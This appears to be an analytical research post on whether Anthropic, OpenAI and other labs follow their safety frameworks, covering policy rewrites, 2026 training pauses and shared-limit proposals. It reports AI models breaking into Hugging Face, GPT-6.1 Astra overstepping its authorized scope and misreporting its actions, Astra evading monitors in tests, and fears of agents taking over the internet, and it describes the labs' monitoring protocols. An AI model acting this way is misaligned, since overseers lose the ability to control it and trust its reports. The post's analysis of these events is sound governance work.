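The argument assumes that rivals are close enough to overtake Anthropic, which is plausible, and that the world is safer with Anthropic ahead. The second assumption weakens with each safeguard Anthropic gives up to keep its lead, because Anthropic's greater caution was supposed to make that lead valuable. Any other developer can make the same argument, including those Anthropic considers less careful. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April 2026, Mowshowitz expects competitors' conduct to become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead whenever stopping would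 be expensive.

Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic is right that only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign hard for regulation, and they think its efforts fall short of this. It could also have made less demanding commitments that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for the goals in its Roadmap.

### Karnofsky's argument about honest measurement

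Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it partly by arguing that the old policy gave the people assessing a model a reason to conclude that it lacked a dangerous ability. Finding that the model had crossed a high threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Suppose a test gives an unclear result and two specialists disagree about whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. Under the old policy, concluding that it had might have stopped the company's main business for months or longer. Under the new one, that conclusion leads mainly to a franker Risk Report, so the specialist who holds it should find it easier to persuade colleagues. This is a good argument for separating the measurement of danger from the decision about what to do. The consequences under the old policy would also explain how a company might always find that its latest model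 falls just short of the threshold.

Anthropic's record suggests that how strong this pressure is depends on how burdensome the safeguards are. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that its model needed them, and later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. When the burden was manageable, an unclear result led to more caution. Karnofsky's concern is with the higher levels, where the burden might have been too great.

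But his argument is evidence against Anthropic having internalized the norm. If everyone at the company had taken it for granted that crossing a threshold meant stopping, they would have been less tempted to misjudge the threshold. Version 3.0 reduces the temptation by removing the consequence, which was the main reason for having the threshold. Williams and Freund worry about the effect on the company's incentives, because a Risk Report that admits an unacceptable risk while justifying deployment would attract much less scrutiny than breaking a promise to pause.

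According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky also argues that companies should be wary of binding commitments because they know too little to choose them wisely. Karnofsky has written down circumstances in which he thinks a unilateral pause would be right, but has not turned them into a rule. This position is reasonable for someone who trusts the company's leaders, but it leaves everyone else relying on a private judgement instead of a rule they could check.

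### Was the promise ever unconditional?

The old policy had an escape clause that Anthropic's critics sometimes pass over. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, broadened the exception considerably. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

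The promise was therefore never unconditional, and for its last sixteen months it openly depended on what rivals did. Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise the policy.

But to use the clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. A rival also had to be at the threshold already or about to reach it. Under version 3.0, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic can be the first to cross the threshold, even if the risk it adds is not small. The rewrite therefore did more than draw attention to an existing exception.

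Anthropic's staff had also described the promise in stronger terms than the clause supported. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy showed clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he considers consistent over time.

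Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. That seems fair to both sides. Close readers of the footnote knew about the exception, but people deciding whether to work for Anthropic had good reason to believe what its senior staff were saying.

### Broken trust

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the rule, which he thinks shows more integrity than silently breaking it later or rewriting it just before a release. But he argues that a company that breaks a promise should face consequences even if breaking it was right. People had chosen where to work and supported the company partly because of its promises. In his view, the policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent", and outsiders can only decide whether to trust Anthropic's leaders.

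Several critics saw a pattern of failed commitments. Ruben Bloom, for example, recalls Anthropic employees saying in 2022 that people could worry less about the company because it was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. When Anthropic later did push the frontier, its safety policy became the new reason to worry less. Bloom's memory of private conversations doesn't prove that Anthropic made an official promise, but people who believe a company's last two commitments failed have less reason to trust the next one.

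Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, began with a rather negative view of the policy and became more positive as they studied it. They describe three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment and honoured it, which Anthropic believed would mean falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer something in return. They prefer the third option and consider the Risk Reports and Roadmap a real gain in transparency, though Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They write that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

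Their verdict was mild partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. If they were right, Anthropic had never internalized a norm of stopping, so the rewrite did not weaken one. It revealed the norm's absence, which the old wording had obscured.

A fourth option was to leave the commitment alone until a model triggered it. This would have kept some pressure on Anthropic to prepare, and the company might still have surprised the sceptics. But even Mowshowitz prefers an early announcement to a late one. People who relied on the promise are better off knowing that the company no longer expects to keep it.

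### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI also has an escape clause. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the April 2025 Preparedness Framework objected to a line saying the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The same revision made previously mandatory testing for some disinformation risks voluntary.

The full clause is narrower than that line suggests. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system, and may then adjust only the safeguards for that area of capability. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's old clause could apply when a rival was only about to cross a threshold, and apparently did not require Anthropic's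 safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's. But it is easy to be slightly more protective than a careless rival, and two developers that each stayed just above the other's lowered standard could both end up with weak safeguards.

Under a less discussed part of its framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and what is publicly known about their safeguards, when it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the adjustment clause, and presumably without the public acknowledgement that the clause requires.

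The biological thresholds themselves are better protected, because the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used a fixed baseline instead of rivals' current models. A rival's release therefore cannot make a model look less dangerous under either framework, though it can change how OpenAI responds to the danger.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced a further revision under different circumstances. The 2025 framework had left the response to Critical capabilities mostly unspecified. It required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted this gap at the time.

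On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it.

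It described stricter practices than before. OpenAI now required stronger isolation for any work that might run a model's code, and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If the monitoring raised a top-priority alert and staff could not show within 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

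OpenAI promised to tighten its framework, at considerable expense, after a failure showed that its existing rules were too lax. Constantin reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic, by contrast, had rewritten its policy because it expected the rules to be too demanding.

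OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by early December. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, and the company judged the model's safeguards sufficient under that framework. It released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains the company's protections for research, internal use and public release, but does not replace the framework.

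OpenAI therefore released its first Critical model before making the update it had expected to make first. This was not clearly a breach, because OpenAI had not promised that order and had described the safeguards it thought such a model needed. But within a month the company both worked out what a Critical model required and decided that its own model met the requirement. If OpenAI had published a standard beforehand, outsiders could have checked that decision against it.

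The stricter practices will also be easier to abandon until OpenAI writes them into the framework. When the new version appears, readers can check whether it makes the monitoring compulsory, keeps the adjustment clause, and still sets a level of danger at which OpenAI must halt.

### Having, reporting and stopping

These revisions make more sense if following a framework involves three norms: having one, reporting under it, and stopping when it requires a stop.

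The first norm seems secure at both companies. Neither suggested doing without a framework, and their critics wanted stricter ones. This norm is also the least burdensome of the three, and the law now supports it.

The norm of reporting became stronger during the same period. Anthropic offered Risk Reports as compensation for its weaker commitments, which would have made little sense if it had expected its audience not to care about the reports. When OpenAI released Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors in adversarial tests. These findings were awkward to publish because OpenAI had just made that kind of monitoring a central safeguard. There is still disagreement about who should check the reports, but a disagreement about how to report is compatible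 with an internalized norm.

By the deliberation test, however, Anthropic had not internalized the norm of stopping at a threshold, because it published a long argument about whether a threshold should bind it at all. More surprisingly, many of its critics have not internalized the norm either. Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to keep its old commitments merely because it made them, if the resulting pause would not make sense. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but he calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks it would be strange to stop because of it. They disagree with Anthropic about whether to pause, but they would also decide the question on its merits.

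The reaction test is harder to apply because people objected to more than one thing. Mowshowitz quotes an observation that opponents of the change tended to talk about broken promises and duties, while supporters talked about consequences. Nearly everyone believes that companies should keep their promises, so anger at a broken promise to pause is good evidence of that general norm, but weaker evidence that people think frontier developers ought to pause. Similar anger at a developer that had never promised to halt, such as Cohere in METR's comparison, would be clearer evidence that people think so.

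Anthropic explained itself and offered repairs, which suggests that it expected disapproval. In Towns and Rumelili's terms, it tried to modify the norm by replacing a duty to stop with a duty to explain why it had not stopped.

Dropping the commitment also changed how to interpret Anthropic's later actions. Under the old policy, a pause might have shown only that the company was afraid to break its word. When Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, it was no longer bound by such a promise. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. He also had more hope for companies taking a stand now, as Anthropic did against the Defense Department, than for promises to take one later.

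## Delays and withheld releases in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up something of commercial value and said safety was the reason. How strongly this suggests an internalized norm depends on what each company lost and on whether its framework required the step or its leaders chose it.

| Step | Date | What the company gave up | Stated reason | Required or chosen |
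|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training | After the July breach, in part until 28 August | Two weeks of training on its newest models, and longer for its largest run | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | Mostly chosen |
| OpenAI restricts Astra | From 7 August | Development time and wide access to the strongest hacking abilities | Possible, then confirmed, Critical capability | Required, though OpenAI chose the safeguards |
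| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | An October launch | Poor results in alignment tests | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | November to January | At least six weeks | Security of model weights, and alignment | Chosen |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | Announced 30 November | Sales of new frontier models | Its misuse filters need to improve | Chosen, by its own account |
| Anthropic waits before using new models for research | Announced 30 November | 14 days' use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | A first step toward limiting how fast AI improves itself | Chosen, as an experiment |

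### OpenAI's August slowdown

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might meet the Critical capability threshold, and that it was pausing any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. According to Fortune (2026), the company linked the training pause to the breach and the further restrictions to Astra's abilities.

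The Preparedness Framework bases safeguards on a model's capabilities, so the pause after the breach looks more like a decision by OpenAI's leaders than the application of a rule. The restrictions on Astra are closer to what the framework called for. OpenAI imposed them before it had established that the model was Critical. It was less cautious in February, when it assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked a kind of autonomy that it had no robust way to test for.

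The halt was only partial. Smaller training runs continued, and other work resumed once it met the new controls. The largest run, for a future version of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August, as OpenAI disclosed when it declared Astra Critical on 1 September. The most expensive part of the halt had ended four days before that announcement. A sceptic could say that OpenAI delayed the verdict until the largest run could resume, but the dates also fit the explanation that it did the required work without waiting for the verdict.

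OpenAI has not published the cost of the pause. Its estimate of roughly 20% overhead for monitoring applies only to the computing it monitors. If that made up a third of all OpenAI's computing, for example, the overhead would be about 7% of the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that a spokesperson told The Register that customers would not pay directly for the monitoring. The monitoring is in one respect better evidence of internalized safety norms than the pause, because the pause ended within weeks, whereas managers have to accept the cost of monitoring again each time they plan a budget.

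OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying that it might be Critical. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that selected organizations would get it first and paying customers "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would also block some legitimate cyberdefense work. OpenAI also warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt ordinary tasks.

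OpenAI accepted a less convenient product and a delay of some weeks, but still launched what it called "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The safeguards may well have been adequate. In tests that tempted a model to attack nearby systems instead of solving its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI credits long-running alignment projects for the improvement, so it is unclear how much the pause contributed.

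### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model was due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety, named two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. They tested whether the model stays within its authorized scope and how it reports its actions.

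OpenAI gave up a product, not just time, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected the model to be a major improvement, especially on tasks it handles without human help. The cancellation was easier for OpenAI because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before.

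A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so customers waited a few weeks longer for a better flagship. Those weeks had some competitive value. The independent tester Artificial Analysis reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then available only to selected users, ranked first among the models it had tested. In November it ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

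It is unclear whether the framework required OpenAI to shelve the model. The framework's thresholds concern abilities, while GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour. But OpenAI had written on 1 September that models with Astra's hacking abilities need a very high standard of alignment. A stronger version would presumably be Critical too, and if so, OpenAI could have concluded that its framework ruled out a release. Jain referred to the company's standards, which could mean either the framework or a separate internal standard.

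OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to withhold it. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product, and another incident two months after the Hugging Face breach would have been very damaging to the company. Even so, safety results took precedence over a launch date. This is relevant to the dispute over the preparedness team, because it was uncertain at the time whether Jain could get an objection upheld.

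OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The scores of GPT-6.2 Astra on the same two evaluations would show whether OpenAI had kept those requirements. If the new model did no better than the one OpenAI withheld, the company must have relaxed the requirements or found another safeguard that it considered sufficient.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's measures came after Amodei (2026) argued publicly in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that models had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that the Hugging Face breach had occurred. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could take over the internet. He thought every frontier developer should act as if the breach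 had happened to it.

He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Now they could, and he believed that using an extra year or two for alignment work would greatly reduce the risk.

The September essay committed Anthropic to only one step, giving outside evaluators lasting access to the company similar to an employee's. Amodei announced the more expensive measures on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary and that no security incident had prompted it.

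*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety work such as alignment. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that this made the announcement more than a delay. The transfers are in some ways better evidence of internalized safety norms than the delay, because a company could announce a delay to a training run that was going to be late anyway, but it cannot take 100 specialists off capabilities work without slowing that work.

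The pause in general releases could become the measure that hurts Anthropic's business most, because it has no end date. Amodei said it would last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improved. The pause did relatively little harm at first, since Claude Fable 5.2 was already on sale and led the Artificial Analysis ranking, but every release by a rival increases the harm.

Amodei describes all these steps as voluntary, but the release pause may not have been entirely so. Anthropic still promises in its policy to keep at least the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, so the policy would have ruled out releasing a new model if the filters could not provide them. The policy also commits Anthropic to stronger safeguards when it has a clear lead. This commitment does not seem to explain the training delay, because Amodei justified the delay's importance by saying that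 American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up about half of its lead. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

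The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research. The forecasters calculate when the model reaches milestones with and without a given measure, and take the median across a wide range of outcomes. The effect is small because Anthropic delays one training run while the rest of its research continues. By the time the run starts, Anthropic's staff may have found better methods to use in it. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

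Under the same model, the 14-day wait matters more than the six-week delay because it recurs with each new AI model and interrupts the use of each one to help build the next. If developers kept it up throughout the automation of AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that legislators begin with 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. Anthropic has promised only a short wait at one company, as an experiment.

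These figures measure how much time the world gains for safety, not what Anthropic loses. Releasing a model six weeks late can cost a company a lot of sales even if its research hardly slows. But Anthropic's competitive position also depends on its research, and if Lifland is right, the delay barely slowed that research. The result of the cost test is therefore weaker than it appeared from the announcement. The AI Futures Project favours an immediate pause in AI research and development, so it had little reason to be impressed by six weeks, though Lifland calls the measures a step in the right direction.

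### Restraint without a rule

Anthropic held back a release nine months after deleting its promise to do so. This could be seen as strong evidence of an internalized norm, since no promise required it any longer. On this reading, Karnofsky was right that Anthropic did not need a binding rule to stop when stopping made sense.

But the same facts suggest that frameworks do not govern such decisions. Anthropic removed a rule partly because it expected the rule to constrain it, and later stopped without any threshold in its policy triggering the decision. Its leaders chose when to stop, for how long, and on what conditions to resume. In the passage announcing the delay, Amodei says only that the required standard of alignment and security is higher than the one Anthropic met at the time. If pretraining starts in January, the public will have no rule for checking whether the company was ready,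 though the embedded evaluators may be able to judge.

Anthropic's delay is evidence that its leaders accept a norm of taking extra time when their safeguards lag behind. It is also evidence against a norm of following the company's framework, because the framework had so little effect on what they did. The evidence from OpenAI's restrictions on Astra is almost the reverse. The restrictions delayed the company by only weeks and ended in a successful launch, but OpenAI cited its framework at each stage, and the framework's threshold affected what staff were allowed to do.

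The old promise could also have stopped Anthropic for much longer, for months or years, while the later delay was six weeks, with a known minimum and a planned end. A company can sincerely accept short delays and still refuse an open-ended one, so the events of November do not show that Anthropic would have kept its old promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes does not, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances that are hard to see from outside.

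Perhaps nobody can yet write a good rule for when to stop. Lifland argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgement calls, and prefers limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research over rules based on capability thresholds. If the science is that immature, leaders who use their judgement are doing the best they can, but the practice then depends on those leaders. By the sponsor test, Anthropic's restraint would be much stronger evidence of an internalized norm if it survived a change of chief executive.

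Both companies say they want to turn the new practices into rules. Amodei hopes to formalize Anthropic's steps over time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says the company is working on a framework to codify this. Both companies are therefore doing more in practice than their written rules require, which is the opposite of decoupling.

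### Other reasons to hold back

Regulation is a plausible motive for OpenAI's conduct in August. SB 53 required the company to follow its own framework, and the European Commission had gained the power to fine developers on 2 August, five days before the first announcement about Astra. However, the Californian penalty is tiny compared with the value of a flagship model. OpenAI had also separated its legal duties from its own policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, covers practices tied to legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework can go further. As with Anthropic's two documents, this separation might mean that the law does not enforce the rule OpenAI applied to Astra.

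Neither law would explain Anthropic's delay very well, because the company postponed a run before there was any new model to assess. The prospect of new laws might explain it better. Lotz notes that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. A company that has already slowed down can help write the new rules and will find them easier to meet.

Government pressure was stronger than any statute. In August, TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported the slowdown alongside a threat of Senate action from Bernie Sanders. Anthropic had seen in June that the Commerce Department could take its best models off the market. Its leaders may have concluded that a voluntary delay was preferable to another forced withdrawal. An official request or warning shortly before the decision would support this explanation.

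Fear of lawsuits could also have made both companies more careful, since a company that released a model after seeing bad test results would struggle to defend itself in court. This explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra particularly well. Amodei wants to keep this legal pressure. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a developer from liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care.

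Anthropic also had a selfish reason to want better security. Its model weights are among its most valuable property, and any company might delay making something so valuable until it could protect it from theft. The alignment work is harder to explain by self-interest, although customers also prefer models that follow instructions.

The timing makes it somewhat less likely that Amodei's essay was meant as publicity for the stock market listing. Anthropic had disclosed a training delay in its October filing, but the essay appeared eleven days after the shares began trading, too late to affect the price at which the company sold them. The essay may have been aimed at the AI safety community. Nolan describes growing criticism from this community, which Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally, and a company that recruits on its reputation for caution cannot easily ignore such criticism.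 If this was the motive, the norm is held at least partly by the people Anthropic wants to hire.

All these pressures could have operated together, and none of them rules out sincere concern. But they mean that every step in the table was taken under more outside pressure than in the ideal case, where a company gives something up even though nobody would have noticed or minded if it had not.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

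OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their releases, but a norm among frontier developers requires more than two of them to follow it, and Google kept releasing models quickly. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon, released on the 18th, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks and matched Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models on 12 October, the month GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

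The rapid releases by Google, Meta and xAI show that OpenAI and Anthropic took a real risk by holding back, because at least one strong competitor was ready to take their place. The pace of these releases does not prove carelessness, since each model may have passed its tests. A list of releases also cannot show which models the three companies decided not to release, or whether they slowed any training. Google initially limited access to Gemini 4 Carbon, which might have been a precaution or an ordinary trial with favoured customers.

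Meta would be a useful comparison because, like OpenAI and Anthropic, it had disclosed that a model accessed real organizations during an evaluation. If Meta also tightened its training in response, the shock of such incidents would be the most likely cause. If it did not, differences between the companies' standards would matter more.

Embedded outside assessment does appear to have spread. In November, two months after Amodei's pledge, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, including METR, would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Amodei thinks one developer can raise the others' standards in this way. But a White House accord had also recommended such steps, and the safety researchers whom OpenAI fired had asked for independent auditors inside the company, so OpenAI had several reasons to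 allow the assessments.

### Asking for shared rules

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, both leading companies asked for rules that would bind their competitors. Amodei wanted legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI could improve itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The legislation would let the government block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

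In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that this is a commitment "every frontier lab should be willing to make". The statement has all the parts of a norm as Jurkovich defines it: an actor, an action and an obligation. However, it does not specify when the obligation would take effect.

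About eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested defining the first threshold by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. Pachocki expects surprising new abilities to appear as the logarithm of perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7. Developers would promise not to cross an agreed limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

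Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that the measure would treat the companies unequally. Models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the usual measure is an average per token:

log perplexity = *L* / *N*

where *L* is the model's total prediction error on a text and *N* is the number of tokens. Suppose that two models predict the same text equally well, with a total error of 900. If one divides the text into 1,300 tokens, its score is about 0.69, inside Pachocki's window. If the other uses 1,800 tokens, its score is 0.5, and it appears to have passed the limit long ago. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit would stop Anthropic first. Dividing the error by the number of characters would remove this particular bias, and Pachocki did propose to combine perplexity with other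 measurements. But the example shows how much a rival would have to check before accepting a competitor's definition of danger.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal also leaves open the exact threshold and what a developer must do to pass it. Without these details, the proposal is a statement of principle rather than a rule that someone can break.

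A developer can hold a strong norm and still want binding rules, just as nearly everyone takes it for granted that murder is wrong and still wants a law against it. The reasons the companies give are better evidence of how strong the norm is. OpenAI says that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to the others. Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Both companies are still weighing the drawbacks of restraint and arguing in public about how much of it is right. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, they are behaving like norm entrepreneurs, because the standard they want is not yet obvious to everyone.
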